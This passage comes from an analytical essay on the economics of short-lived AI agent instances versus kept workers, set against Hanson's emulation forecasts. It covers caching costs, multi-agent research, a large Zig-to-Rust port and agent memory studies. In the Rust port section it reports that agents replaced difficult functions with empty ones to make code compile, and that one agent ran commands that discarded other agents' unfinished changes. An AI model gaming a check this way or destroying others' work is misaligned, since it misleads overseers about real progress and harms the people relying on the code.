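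An agent is an instance that can use tools. The model writes a command, such as a web search. The software around it runs the command, adds the result to the working text and sends the full text back to the model. This repeats until the task is finished. The model does nothing for that session between requests, so to end an instance, the software only has to stop sending its text.

One agent can also start others. Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* (2025) describes a lead agent that receives a user's question, writes a plan and saves it outside its working text, because the system cuts that text off at 200,000 tokens. The lead agent then starts several subagents and gives each a brief with an objective, a format for the answer, advice on tools and sources, and the limits of the task. Each subagent starts with its own working text, searches the web and returns its findings.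 The lead agent combines them, and may start more subagents before it answers. According to *Anthropic Context Engineering*, a set of notes on the company's engineering posts, a subagent may use tens of thousands of tokens but typically returns a summary of 1,000 to 2,000, and the lead agent never receives the rest.

### The cost of a long working text

Language models don't need rest and nobody pays them a wage, so an employer can't save on upkeep by discarding them. It can save on working text. Every request includes everything that came before it, so each step of a long session costs more than the last. If a session has n steps and each adds k tokens, the total input is:

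total input = k · n · (n + 1) / 2

Suppose a firm has 20 unrelated research questions. Each takes ten steps, and each step adds 3,000 tokens of search results. If one agent answers all 20, it makes 200 requests, the last of which contains 600,000 tokens, and the model processes 60.3 million tokens in total. If 20 agents answer one question each, the model processes 3.3 million, about an eighteenth as many.

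Providers reduce this cost with prompt caching, which stores the result of processing a text so that a later request can reuse it. Anthropic's *Pricing* lists its model Claude Opus 5.5 at $4 per million tokens of new input. Processing a text and storing the result for five minutes costs $5 per million tokens, and reading the result back costs 20 cents per million. The table applies these prices to the 20 questions and leaves out the cost of the answers.

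| | No caching | Earlier text read from the cache |
|---|---|---|
| One agent answers 20 questions | $241 | $14.94 |
| 20 agents answer one question each | $13.20 | $3.54 |

Even with caching, the single agent costs about four times as much, although it does the same searches. Reading the subagents' summaries would add only about 12 cents to the cost of the cheaper method. The gap depends on how long the sessions are and how much the questions overlap. If answering the fifteenth question requires material from the fourteenth, a fresh agent has to find that material again or read about it in its brief.

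A long working text can also make answers worse, because the model may fail to use a relevant fact among hundreds of thousands of tokens of old search results. Separate sessions keep most of that material out of the lead agent's working text.

Leaving an agent idle costs almost nothing. Anthropic's hosting service for agents charges 8 cents an hour for running time and nothing for idle time. But the cache of processed text expires, so if an agent with 600,000 tokens of working text resumes the next morning, the model has to process all of it again, and the first request costs at least $2.40. The first request of a new agent that starts from a 2,000-token summary costs less than a cent. The firm therefore has to decide whether the other 598,000 tokens are worth $2.40 and the higher price of every later step. They probably aren't if the research question is finished.

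### A prompt that many agents share

Subagents often need the same background before they can start. Suppose 20 of them need the same prompt containing a client's contracts, which is 100,000 tokens, or about as long as a book. At Opus 5.5 prices, processing it from scratch for each subagent costs 40 cents, or $8 in total. With caching, the first subagent's request stores the prompt for 50 cents and the other 19 read it for 2 cents each, for a total of 88 cents.

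| Subagents | Processed afresh each time | Stored once, then read from the cache |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $0.40 | $0.50 |
| 2 | $0.80 | $0.52 |
| 20 | $8.00 | $0.88 |
| 100 | $40.00 | $2.48 |

The cached prompt serves the same purpose as a prepared snapshot, but the preparation is reading the prompt instead of a night's sleep. In both cases, a single copy saves nothing, two copies are enough to save money, and the cost per copy falls as more copies share the preparation.

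The calculation assumes that each subagent makes one request. If each makes ten, the model processes the prompt 200 times, which costs $80 without caching and $4.48 with it. The prompt would also cost $4.48 with caching if one agent did all the work in 200 requests, because that agent would have to send it each time. Dividing the work among new instances therefore needn't raise the cost of shared background, as long as the first request has stored the prompt before the others begin and they all finish before it expires. Storing the prompt for an hour instead of five minutes raises the initial charge for it from 50 to 80 cents.

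Only background that differs between subagents adds to the briefing cost. Developers have had trouble with this part of the briefing. Anthropic found that short instructions such as "research the semiconductor shortage" were too vague. One subagent investigated the 2021 shortage of car chips, while two others duplicated each other's work on 2025 supply chains. Early versions of the lead agent also started as many as 50 subagents for simple questions. Anthropic now tells the lead agent how much effort to allow: one agent with three to ten tool calls for a simple fact, two to four subagents for a comparison, and more than ten subagents for complex research.

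### One agent or several

In the company's internal tests, a lead agent running Claude Opus 4 with subagents running Claude Sonnet 4 scored 90.2 per cent higher than a single Opus 4 agent. If the maximum score was 100 per cent, the single agent scored at most about 53 per cent. One task was to name every board member of the information technology companies in the S&P 500. The single agent searched slowly, one company after another, and failed, while the lead agent divided the companies among subagents and got the right answers.

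Much of this improvement may have come from using more tokens. Agents typically use about four times as many tokens as an ordinary chat, and multi-agent systems use about 15 times as many, so the team probably used nearly four times as many as the single agent. In a separate analysis of BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure facts online, Anthropic found that token use alone explained 80 per cent of the variation in performance. A comparison with equal token budgets would better test whether several agents outperform one.

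These figures differ from those in the earlier example, where 20 agents were much cheaper than one, because that example kept the amount of searching fixed. A research system starts extra subagents mainly to search more. If the score nearly doubles while token use nearly quadruples, each point of the score takes about twice as many tokens. Anthropic therefore recommends the method only for tasks valuable enough to justify the expense.

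Anthropic's lead agent starts three to five subagents at once, and each uses three or more tools at once. Working in parallel also cut research time by up to 90 per cent for complex questions. One slow subagent would reduce the gain, because the lead agent waits for the whole group and can't redirect any of them while they work.

In June 2025, Anthropic's engineers judged a single agent better for work in which every part depends on the others or all the agents need the same information. They put most programming in this group and added that agents were not yet good at delegating to one another in real time. Models have improved a good deal since then. Anthropic also now offers most of its models with context windows of a million tokens at no extra charge per token, so fewer tasks need several agents just to fit all the information in.

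Developers also keep an agent going when it is halfway through a job. Anthropic found that restarting after a fault was expensive and frustrating for users, so its system saves regular checkpoints and resumes from where the fault occurred. When engineers update the software, they leave the old version running beside the new one to avoid disrupting agents in the middle of their work. An instance's working text is most valuable just before it finishes the task, and may have almost no value once the task is done.

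### Sixty-four agents and one program

*Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes a much larger use of short-lived agents, in this case for programming. Jarred Sumner created Bun, a tool that runs JavaScript programs, and wanted to translate its 535,496 lines of code from the programming language Zig into Rust, which prevents many memory errors automatically. He used about 50 automated workflows over 11 days, with some 64 agents working at the peak. Anthropic had bought Bun in December 2025 and Sumner works there, so he had a reason to present the company's models favourably.

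Sumner spent about three hours working out translation rules with the model, which wrote them in a guide. A separate workflow determined how the new program should handle each piece of memory and put the results in a table for the other agents. He then tested the method on three files before applying it to all 1,448. This resembles Hanson's worker who plans a job and then splits into copies, except that Sumner's agents had to read the plan because they had no memory of making it. The preparation was a small part of the job, and every agent could use it.

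For each file, one agent wrote the translation, two reviewed it and another made the corrections. If every role for every file went to a new instance, the first draft alone used 5,792 instances. The reviewers started with only the changed code, without the first agent's reasoning. Sumner compares this to human programming teams, where someone else checks a change because its author is biased towards getting it accepted. In one case, a reviewer caught a fault in code that had compiled without errors. The code gave a block of memory to a software library to close later, but then freed the block itself. The library would have gone on using that memory and then freed it a second time.

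A fresh start can stop one agent's mistaken reasoning from misleading the next, but it doesn't help when the mistake is in the instructions. Sumner told the agents to get all the code to compile, and they began replacing difficult functions with empty ones. The problem stopped a few hours after he changed one prompt. A fault in the model itself would be harder to remove, because the reviewers were instances of the same model and could have missed the same things.

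The agents also interfered with one another's files, even though each had its own working text. About two minutes into the main run, one agent used a command that set aside everyone's unfinished changes, and another used one that discarded them. Sumner had to forbid such commands. That ended these collisions, but the agents worked too slowly, so he divided them among four separate copies of the code to speed them up.

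The finished translation passed Bun's entire test suite on every platform, with no tests skipped or deleted. Bun reports finding 19 things that the translation broke, and has since fixed them all. Sumner estimates that three engineers who knew the code well would have needed about a year to do the same work. The job was unusually easy to divide, because the old code specified what each new file had to do and more than a million automatic checks could test the result. The translation shows that Anthropic's judgement about programming no longer holds for every large project. It is weaker evidence about designing a new program, where nobody could write the guide in advance.

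The port used 5.9 billion tokens of new input, 690 million tokens of output and 72 billion tokens read from the cache, and cost around $165,000. This total is consistent with prices of $10, $50 and $1 per million tokens respectively, which Anthropic still lists for some older models. At those prices, the cached text cost about $72,000. Processing it afresh each time would have cost $720,000, making the whole job nearly five times as expensive.

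An hour of one agent's running time would have cost about $10 if all 64 agents had run for the whole 11 days, but 64 was the peak, so the true figure is higher. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* describes a research project in which nine agents ran in parallel for a combined 800 hours at a cost of roughly $18,000, or $22.50 an hour. The agents closed 97 per cent of the target performance gap, while two human researchers closed 23 per cent in a week. The agents averaged 89 hours each and shared their findings in a common forum, so they were more like a team kept on for a whole project than workers started for one-hour tasks and then discarded, although each agent may have gone through several instances.

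### How many agents, and how long they last

Anthropic said in September 2026 that its most-used internal platform had about 30,000 agents doing research and engineering work at any one time in August, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*. Soni's *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* gives the same number. The count covers only that platform and excludes customers' agents.

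The number of instances that end each day depends on how long each one lasts. With 30,000 running at once, 720,000 would end every day if each lasted an hour, but only 30,000 if each lasted a day. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports that Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, typically works for about 45 seconds before it stops and a person can respond. The longest 0.1% of these stretches lasted over 45 minutes by January 2026, up from under 25 minutes in October 2025. A session can include many stretches, so most instances probably last longer than 45 seconds.

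Short-lived digital workers are therefore already common, which supports part of Hanson's forecast. But he expected employers to use them to avoid paying for rest, whereas developers use them to avoid paying for old text. Larger discounts for reading from the cache could quickly reduce the cost of old text, but they wouldn't make an emulation's sleep cheaper. The discount is 90 per cent on most of Anthropic's models, 95 per cent on Opus 5.5 and 97.5 per cent on the company's most expensive recent models. At the largest discount, the single agent that answered 20 questions would have cost about $9 instead of $14.94, if the other prices had stayed the same.

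### What counts as one worker

It is also unclear whether ending an instance discards anybody. Some people think language models have no minds, in which case an instance is a text and a series of calculations, and ending it harms no one. Others think a model might have a mind but disagree about what counts as one individual. If the individual is the stored model, it survives as long as the weights do, and ending an instance is more like finishing a conversation than dying. If it is the instance, Anthropic's platform may create and end hundreds of thousands of individuals a day. If it is the character that all the instances share, such as Claude's manner and values, it would survive in any model that reproduced it closely enough.

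Even an instance may not be a single continuous thing. A provider can send successive requests from one session to different machines, and one machine can work on many sessions at once. Only the working text connects the steps of a session, and a developer can give the same text to 20 new instances. On Parfit's view, all 20 would be psychologically continuous with the original, if a language model has a psychology at all. The connection is much weaker when a subagent with 30,000 tokens of working text leaves only a 1,500-token summary, which gives the lead agent the subagent's findings but very little of how it reached them.

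## What agents keep when an instance ends

Because sessions don't change the stored model, a new instance has to repeat the last one's discoveries unless someone has saved them. The survey *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents* (2026) gives the example of an assistant that spends a week debugging a large program. Without memory, it has to find its way around the files again every Monday, and it may retry the exact fix that failed on Friday. If saved notes or training could prevent this, a firm could end its agents after every task and lose little, but otherwise the lost experience would give it a reason to keep them running.

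### Four ways to carry experience forward

Suppose an agent repairing a law firm's billing software discovers that the tests fail whenever two run at once. It tries two fixes that don't work before finding one that does.

The simplest way to save this is in notes. The agent writes "run the billing tests one at a time" in a file, and the firm's software adds the file to the working text of later instances. Some systems search a large collection of notes and supply only those that seem relevant. A note preserves only what the agent chose to write down, so the two failed fixes are lost if the agent left them out. *Object-Centric Environment Modeling for Agentic Tasks* (2026) warns that a large collection of notes may become outdated, repetitive or contradictory, and is hard to check.

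The agent could instead save a procedure, such as a script that runs the tests in the right order. *Bilevel Optimization of Agent Skills via Monte Carlo Tree Search* (2026) describes an early example in which the agent Voyager played the video game *Minecraft* and built a library of code it had checked. Agent Skills, a standard format that Anthropic has published for such procedures, lets an agent load the details only when it needs them. A later instance can use a saved procedure without knowing how it was developed, but may not know when the procedure will fail.

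Software can also compress a long working text into a summary that lets the same session or a new instance continue. The summary keeps the gist but may lose the reasons for a decision. Patel (2025), in *Why I don't think AGI is right around the corner*, complained that Claude Code would often undo an improvement they had worked out together, because the summary didn't explain it. A well-organised record can still be more useful than the full text. In one test in *How Strongly Should Task State Influence an LLM Agent?* (2026), agents that kept their own ledger of the task's status succeeded in 70 per cent of 128 episodes, compared with 38 per cent for agents with only the raw transcript.

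Finally, a developer can train the model further on records of past work, which changes its weights. Every later instance benefits without any extra text to process, and training can pass on habits that nobody has put into words. Training usually loses the details of particular sessions, and it may damage what the model already knew, a problem researchers call catastrophic forgetting. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* explains that researchers first observed this problem in tiny models more than 35 years ago, and that it still affects large language models.

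### Agents that keep their history

In *From AutoResearch to Continual AutoResearch*, Qin, Deng and colleagues (2026) gave five agents several series of related machine-learning problems, usually with 30 minutes for each problem. One version of each agent kept its conversation and files from one problem to the next, while the other started every problem from nothing. The best solutions from the versions that kept their history were ahead by an average of 24 points on a 100-point scale after a quarter of the time, and by 1.2 points at the deadline.

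The early lead was large partly because an agent scored zero until it submitted something that worked. Keeping their history helped the models Kimi K3 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 submit their first working solutions 9.2 and 8.6 minutes sooner, respectively. These figures are close to a direct measurement of the time needed to brief a new instance, which was nearly a third of a half-hour task for those two agents and less for the others.

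Only Sonnet 4.6 gave clearly better final answers, by 7.6 points. Two other agents gained less than half a point, and the two strongest, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, lost almost a point. Most of the comparisons used a single pair of runs, so the small differences mean little. The kept agents could also reuse their old code, which a firm could save even if it ended the agent. The experiment doesn't separate this benefit from that of remembering the conversation.

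Asawa, Glaze and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Learning Bench*, chose problems in which experience should matter more. In one, an agent answers 40 questions about a database whose tables and columns have obscure names. It can make up to 15 exploratory queries per question and scores higher if it uses fewer. Halfway through, the names and formats change, so some of what the agent has learned becomes false. The researchers measured learning as a share of the possible improvement:

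gain = (score with experience − score without) / (best possible score − score without)

An agent that scores 40 out of 100 without experience and 55 with it has gained 15 of a possible 60 points, or 25 per cent. The best system in the study averaged about 25 per cent on this measure across six fields.

| Model | What it kept | Gain | Cost per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Full transcript | 25.4% | $30.40 |
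| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Its own notes | 18.2% | $31.50 |
| GPT-5.4 | Full transcript | 20.1% | $18.40 |
| GPT-5.4 | Memories picked out by software | 20.2% | $18.30 |
| GPT-5.4 | Its own notes | 7.8% | $14.30 |
| GPT-5.4 | A playbook updated after each problem | 8.6% | $62.80 |

Every system gained something on average, but none of the methods for condensing experience clearly beat keeping the whole transcript. Agents also held on to early mistakes despite feedback. In a series about disease studies, they learned almost nothing, although experts had confirmed that the series contained a pattern to learn.

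A firm can save an instance's full transcript, end the instance and later start new ones from the same text, if it pays to process the text again. The success of the full transcript therefore doesn't show that a firm has to keep an instance running.

### Lessons without the agent that learned them

A short list of lessons costs less to process. In *How Much Should an Agent Remember?*, Jayaram, Isahagian and colleagues (2026) had a model write one to three lessons from the record of each of its finished runs. They merged the duplicates and gave the list to new instances, which had nothing else from the earlier runs. The 168 test tasks were everyday jobs in simulated email, payment and shopping apps. The last column below is calculated from the two before it.

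| Model | Lessons supplied | Tasks completed | Tokens per task | Tokens per completed task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | None | 79.8% | 148,000 | 185,000 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | All 191 | 89.3% | 263,000 | 295,000 |
| gpt-oss-120b | None | 39.9% | 110,000 | 276,000 |
| gpt-oss-120b | All 199 | 51.2% | 166,000 | 324,000 |
| gpt-oss-120b | About 29, selected | 55.4% | 116,000 | 209,000 |

This is good evidence that a firm can keep a lesson and discard the copy that learned it. DeepSeek completed 16 more tasks with the list of lessons, but used 59 per cent more tokens per success because it had to process the list at every step. The weaker model, gpt-oss-120b, did better with a small selection of lessons and used about a quarter fewer tokens per success than with none. Another model, GLM-5, completed the same share of tasks with or without its lessons. All the researchers work for IBM,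 which uses the method in its products, but they report the method's failures in some detail.

An early version of the list reduced DeepSeek's lessons to 12 general rules. It raised DeepSeek's completion rate by only 2.9 points, compared with 9.5 for the full list of 191 lessons. Of those 191, 144 came from a single run, so much of the useful experience was in odd details that a summary would probably leave out.

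Another failure came from a lesson that several runs had produced independently, which was to keep reading pages of results until one contained fewer items than the page limit. The agent assumed the limit was 20, but the default was 5, so it stopped after the first page and failed a task it had passed without any lessons. The researchers had to correct the lesson by hand.

Qin and colleagues also tried passing on lessons without the agent, with weaker results. They gave new instances summary cards from related problems, cards from unrelated problems, or no cards. The relevant cards changed how the agents started and searched but did not consistently improve their final answers. In one case, very specific cards led Sonnet 4.6 to keep using a weaker kind of statistical model.

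Agents may be better at following instructions than at writing them. In *SkillsBench* (2026), one session wrote procedures and a fresh session used them. Pass rates were 8.1 to 11.5 percentage points lower than with no procedures, whereas curated procedures raised them by 18.2 to 24.8 points. *SoK* (2026) reports an earlier round of the same benchmark, in which the small model Claude Haiku 4.5 passed 27.7 per cent of tasks with procedures, while the larger Opus 4.5 passed 22 per cent without them. But according to *SkillLearnBench* (2026), the agents wrote their procedures straight from a task description. If so, those procedures are a poor test of what an agent could write after practice.

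A note is also worth less if a new instance could easily find the same information. A description of a project's code saves a new coding agent little, because the agent can look through the code itself. More than 60,000 public projects include a standing file that describes the project to coding agents. Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating AGENTS.md*, tested four agents with and without such files on 438 programming tasks. Files that an agent had written after looking through the code raised costs by 20 to 23 per cent and did not significantly change the success rate. Files written by the projects' own developers did better than the agent-written ones, but not significantly better than no file.

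An employer's preferences are harder to rediscover. *MetaClaw* (2026) introduced a test that simulates a series of workdays in which a user's feedback changes the rules the agent must follow. When *SCLATE* (2026) ran this test on ten models, every form of memory worked better than none. Elaborate memory systems still did worse than the agents' built-in notes in 11 of 50 comparisons.

Memories of past tasks can make an agent much worse at a new task that only resembles an earlier one. *When Successful Memories Mislead Embodied Agents* (2026) reports results for two models on 134 simulated household tasks. The smaller model succeeded in 72.4 per cent of them with no memory and 20.1 per cent with full records of past runs. The larger model fell from 87.3 to 69.4 per cent. Adapting the old procedure to the new task before using it raised the rates to 81.3 per cent for the smaller model and 93.3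 per cent for the larger, although only the larger model's improvement over no memory was statistically significant.

Agents can also record their experience wrongly. Memory had no clear effect on robot planning in *From Language to Action* (2026), possibly because agents had stored some failed runs as successes. Jayaram and colleagues avoided this problem because their benchmark measured whether each run succeeded. A firm that discards its agents and keeps their lessons would need a similar check. This is easy when software fails a test but difficult when a client may not act on legal advice for years.

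### The dispute over learning on the job

Continual learning means learning from new experience without losing old knowledge. Patel argued in June 2025 that its absence was a major reason large companies weren't using language models to transform their work. He had spent perhaps a hundred hours building small tools for his podcast, and rated the models five out of ten at simple jobs such as tidying transcripts. His human editors had become very good by noticing many small things, but the models did not improve this way, however much he changed their instructions.

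In 2025, Dwarkesh Patel compared AI models' difficulty learning on the job to teaching the saxophone by sending each student away after one mistake and giving the next student written notes. A firm that relies on short-lived copies faces the same problem. Patel thought that if AI progress stopped that year, less than a quarter of white-collar employment would disappear. He gave even odds that by 2032 an AI would be able to learn any white-collar job as easily as a person does.

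Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, agreed that this was a serious obstacle, according to Transformer. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in August 2025 that there was some evidence the problem was easier than it seemed. His colleague Sholto Douglas predicted a satisfying solution in 2026. The blogger Zvi was also less sceptical than Patel in *Dwarkesh Patel on Continual Learning*, where he writes that once he has worked out how to make AI do something, the problem is solved for good. On this view, one person's effort in setting up a task can replace much of the agent's own learning.

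Another reply is that a long enough working text would make changes to the weights unnecessary. Patel considers this in a later essay, Dwarkesh Podcast's *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job*. People often say that a new employee takes six months to become useful, so perhaps an agent could keep six months of work in its text. If it read and wrote 50,000 tokens on each of 125 working days, the total would be 6.25 million tokens, about six times the limit for most of Anthropic's current models. Rereading that text would cost $1.25 a step even at Opus 5.5's price for cached text, or $250 for a day of 200 steps.

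Patel himself objects that what an instance learns is wasted unless it gets back into the weights. He estimates that AI companies use 30 to 50 per cent of their computing to run models for users, and that this work does almost nothing to improve the models. If the models did learn from this work, the lessons from every job could reach every copy, which would be merging on a very large scale.

In December 2025, Patel wrote in a Dwarkesh Podcast post that companies would probably release something they called continual learning within a year, but that human-level learning might take another five to ten years. That prediction looks about right so far. Anthropic is testing a feature called "dreaming", which cleans up an agent's saved memories and, according to Jayaram and colleagues, resolves contradictions by keeping the newest entry. It improves the agent's notes but doesn't teach the model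 anything. *Continual Learning Exam* (2026) still calls continual learning a key challenge for agents.

Rich Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, is more optimistic, calling catastrophic forgetting "totally curable" in Sequoia Capital's *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*. He has an interest in making this claim because he co-founded Oak Lab, a company set up to build agents that learn continuously.

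Some employers may not want the method even if it works. IBM's Gabe Goodhart points out in the company's article *AI inches toward a more human kind of memory* that fixed weights help people trust a model, because what worked yesterday should work today. A model that kept learning might behave differently for each user. Shulman gave a similar reason for replacing emulations before their values could drift.

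Patel was right that models learn poorly on the job, but it is less clear how much this limits their economic value. Nobody can check his estimate for white-collar employment, because it assumed that progress stopped in June 2025, and it didn't. Anthropic already uses large numbers of agents with fixed weights for its own research and engineering. In the experiment by Qin and colleagues, experience also improved the strongest models' final answers the least. But a stronger model still can't know in advance what a particular podcaster likes. Continual learning probably matters most in jobs like those of Patel's editors, where much of the skill is knowing one employer's taste.

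### What an emulation could pass on

An emulation has no working text to copy, because human memories are changes in the brain. According to Transformer, the hippocampus stores new memories quickly, in fairly separate groups of neurons, while the neocortex changes gradually.

A snapshot of an emulated lawyer at the end of the day would preserve everything she had learned, including what she couldn't put into words. Because that learning would be stored only as part of her whole mind, her employer could restart her but might not be able to give her experience to another copy. Comparing her morning and evening snapshots would show which connections had changed, but not what the changes meant or how to make them in a copy whose own day had changed different connections.

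She could still leave a written report for the template. The experiments with agents suggest that she should include odd details as well as general rules, and that someone should check the report. The template would need to read it only once, whereas DeepSeek had to process its lessons at every step.

The closest equivalent to training on past records would be for the template to relive the copies' days through recordings of what they saw and heard. A language model can be trained on thousands of records at once, but a brain can live through only one day at a time, so reliving the 12-hour shifts of 1,000 lawyers would take 12,000 hours of running time, as much as the original work. Even then, the template might not acquire a surgeon's manual skill, since watching an operation is different from performing one. An employer who wanted to keep that kind of skill would probably have to keep the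 copy that had it.

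## How the forecast changes when its assumptions change

An employer who keeps a digital worker pays for its rest. Using short-lived copies avoids that cost, but the employer must pay to brief each copy, may have to pay to end it, and loses what the copy has learned. Converting these costs into hours of running time shows how far each assumption can change before the other option becomes cheaper.

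### One model for both kinds of worker

Let a useful hour be the amount of work that an experienced kept worker does in an hour. In multiples of the running cost, each useful hour costs:

kept worker = 1 + u

short-lived copy = 1 + x + (b + e) / T

The copy is cheaper than the kept worker when u is greater than x + (b + e) / T. The kept worker's upkeep is u, in hours of rest per hour of work. The extra time a copy needs for each hour of work, because it lacks the kept worker's experience, is x. If the copy takes 75 minutes to do an hour's work, x is 0.25. The time it takes to brief the copy is b, in hours, and e is any charge for ending the copy, converted into hours of running time. T is the length of the task in useful hours.

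The model assumes that running time costs the same at every speed, storage is free and no hardware stands idle. It also assumes that the kept worker always has another task waiting and needs no briefing for it, which favours the kept worker. The assumptions that briefings leave nothing out and copies never take a break favour the copies. The model also ignores the rest a template needs before its employer takes the snapshot. Spreading 12 hours of rest over 1,000 one-hour copies adds only 0.012 to the cost of an hour. With 100 copies it adds 0.12, more than a six-minute briefing adds.

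| Case | Kept worker | Short-lived copy |
|---|---|---|
| Base case: one-hour task, 12 hours' upkeep per 12 worked, 6 minutes' briefing | 2 | 1.1 |
| Base case, but the mind needs only short breaks | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| Base case, but briefing takes an hour | 2 | 2 |
| Base case, but ending a copy costs one running hour | 2 | 2.1 |
| Base case, but copies lack a year's experience | 2 | 1.63 |
| 12-hour task with one hour's briefing | 2 | 1.08 |

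The figure for the 12-hour task is slightly too low, because a copy would tire during such a long shift. Six minutes of rest per hour would raise it to about 1.18. For a five-minute task with a six-minute briefing, the figure would be 2.2, so an employer would do better to give the task to a kept worker.

The case with lost experience uses a measurement from a car-glass company, where most people work alone and their output is easy to count. *Tenure and output* (Shaw and Lazear, 2008) found that workers there produced 53 per cent more after a year than when they were hired, and learned fastest in the first eight months. If every copy started from a snapshot of a new recruit, each would need 1.53 hours to do what a veteran does in one. Each copy would still be cheaper than a veteran, because the employer also has to pay for the veteran's evenings and nights.

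This is a harsh assumption, because the employer could take the snapshot later. Andrew Weiss studied newly hired production workers and found large improvements in the first few months but none that he could detect after six. A firm with similar work could run one template for six months and then start every copy from it, which would bring x close to zero. It couldn't do the same with knowledge that only one client's lawyer needs.

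### How much rest a mind needs

The base case assumes 12 hours of upkeep a day, based on Hanson's guess about the working day. Other plausible values give quite different results. For the workaholics in Caplan's Econlib review, who might work 15 hours a day, each useful hour takes 1.6 hours of running time. The case with only short breaks uses Hanson's estimate, quoted by Slate Star Codex, that breaks take up about a tenth of the working day.

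Hanson's figure of a tenth may be too low for work that needs constant concentration. Times Higher Education describes a model of fatigue by Baucells and Zhao, who applied it to marking exams. They assumed that an academic marks at most six papers an hour. In ten hours without a break, the academic would mark 15 papers, a quarter of the number possible at the top rate. At Hanson's rate of decline, the academic would mark about 42.

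Their best schedule for the day has three breaks, the first a 46-minute rest after two hours and three minutes of marking. That is about 22 minutes of rest per hour of work, nearly four times Hanson's six. A mind that never slept but tired in this way would cost 1.37 per useful hour, so fresh one-hour copies at 1.1 would still save a fifth. These figures come from equations rather than observations of people marking exams.

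Copies would save even more on work that people can do well for only part of the day. *How Long Can People Usefully Work?*, a post reviewing evidence on working hours, reports that productive people commonly describe three to five hours of intense work on their main task each day, plus several hours of easier work. If the kept worker does four hours of intense work a day and nothing else of value to the employer, each useful hour costs 6. If the worker also does eight hours of easier work worth half as much per hour, the cost falls to 3. Copies started from a rested snapshot and stopped after an hour would cost 1.1 per useful hour in both cases.

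The post gives more weight to these anecdotes than to the formal research on working hours. They are still only anecdotes, and a person who thinks hard for four hours may be using the easier hours to prepare for those four. If so, an employer couldn't copy only the good hours.

### Assumptions that offset each other

A long briefing costs much less per copy when many copies share it. If n one-hour copies start from the same briefed snapshot, the briefing adds b/n to the cost of each hour. A kept worker still costs 2. The table leaves out all other costs.

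| Shared briefing | Used for 1 task | 10 tasks | 100 tasks | 1,000 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 2 | 1.1 | 1.01 | 1.001 |
| 10 hours | 11 | 2 | 1.1 | 1.01 |
| 100 hours | 101 | 11 | 2 | 1.1 |

The employer breaks even when the number of one-hour tasks equals the number of hours of briefing. A lawyer might need ten hours to study a property company's leases. If the company has 100 leases to renew, and each copy also needs six minutes to study its own lease, the cost is 1.2 per useful hour. If the company has only five leases, the briefing alone adds 2 per useful hour, and keeping the lawyer on is cheaper.

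Copies can share a briefing more easily if they run in parallel. If 100 copies work one after another, the last starts more than four days after the briefing, and the facts may have changed. Copies that all work at once finish when the briefing is little more than an hour old. A shared briefing helps less with work that has to be done in sequence, because the briefing can go out of date and each step may depend on what the previous copy did.

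Sharing doesn't reduce a retirement charge, because each copy has to be retired separately. But the employer can spread the charge over more work by giving each copy more tasks. Suppose one copy handles 12 one-hour tasks in a day, with six minutes of briefing for each, and retiring it costs as much as running it for an hour. Each useful hour then costs 1.18 times the price of a running hour, compared with 2.1 times if a different copy handles each task. A charge of this size would therefore lead employers to replace hour-long copies with day-long ones.

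Other changes to the assumptions reverse the result only in combination. With six minutes' briefing, losing a year's experience raises the copy's cost to 1.63, but the copy is still cheaper than a kept worker that needs 12 hours of upkeep. A 15-hour working day lowers the kept worker's cost to 1.6, which is also not enough on its own. With both changes, the kept worker is cheaper by 0.03. If the kept worker needed only short breaks, it would cost 1.1, and the inexperienced copies would cost nearly 50% more.

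In the base case, a copy is cheaper than a kept worker if its briefing takes less than an hour. If the copy also lacks a year's experience, that limit falls to 28 minutes.

### Which assumptions reverse the result

The next table changes one assumption at a time and shows where the two workers cost the same. Both kinds of copy need six minutes of briefing, except in rows that change the briefing time. The last column ignores the breaks either worker would take during a 12-hour shift.

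| Assumption | Base value | Costs are equal for one-hour copies at | Costs are equal for 12-hour copies at |
|---|---|---|---|
| Upkeep per 12 hours worked | 12 hours | 1.2 hours | 6 minutes |
| Briefing per copy | 6 minutes | 1 hour | 12 hours |
| Charge for ending a copy | None | 54 minutes | 11.9 hours |
| Extra time for lack of experience | None | 90 per cent | 99 per cent |

The assumption about upkeep matters most because it is more likely than those in the other rows to change enough to reverse the result across most of the economy. Partly reducing the need for sleep would only shrink the saving from day-long copies, but removing it altogether would leave almost nothing to save. Digital workers that aren't copied brains already don't need sleep.

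General skill gained from repeating a task usually only shrinks the saving, because an employer can put that skill in the snapshot and 53 per cent is well below 90. Knowledge of a particular case can reverse the result. A lawyer who has attended 99 days of a trial knows things that a fresh copy might need weeks to learn, and no other copies would share the cost. Keeping the lawyer is far cheaper whether x or b represents those weeks.

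Each copy incurs the charges for briefing and ending it only once, so these charges reverse the result mainly for short tasks. They are a stronger objection to Hanson's forecast that many copies will last about an hour than to his wider claim that copies will stop before they need to sleep. Low interest rates would make the cost of compulsory retirement more likely to reverse the result, whereas archiving copies would hardly change the figures.

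One suitable template that is willing to be copied for short-lived work can be enough, even if it is somewhat slower than the best worker. If nobody agreed, and employers couldn't compel anyone, there would be no short-lived copies, however much employers offered to pay.

These cost gaps matter more the closer the market pushes wages to cost. In *The Age of Em*, Hanson hints at wages 50 per cent above subsistence rather than only 1 per cent, according to a 2016 review on the Bayesian Investor blog. If the going price is 50 per cent above the cheaper worker's cost, a worker that costs less than one and a half times as much is still profitable. Kept workers could then compete with inexperienced copies, and one-hour copies could remain profitable despite the retirement charge. But a kept worker would still lose money in the base case, where it costs 1.8 times as much as a copy. With a margin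 of 1 per cent, even the small gap between costs of 2 and 2.1 would make the more expensive worker unprofitable.

Hanson briefly discusses some of these changes as variations on his main scenario. They include laws that restrict copying, faster progress in other AI software, and mind merging, which would lower x.

### Reasons that don't depend on rest

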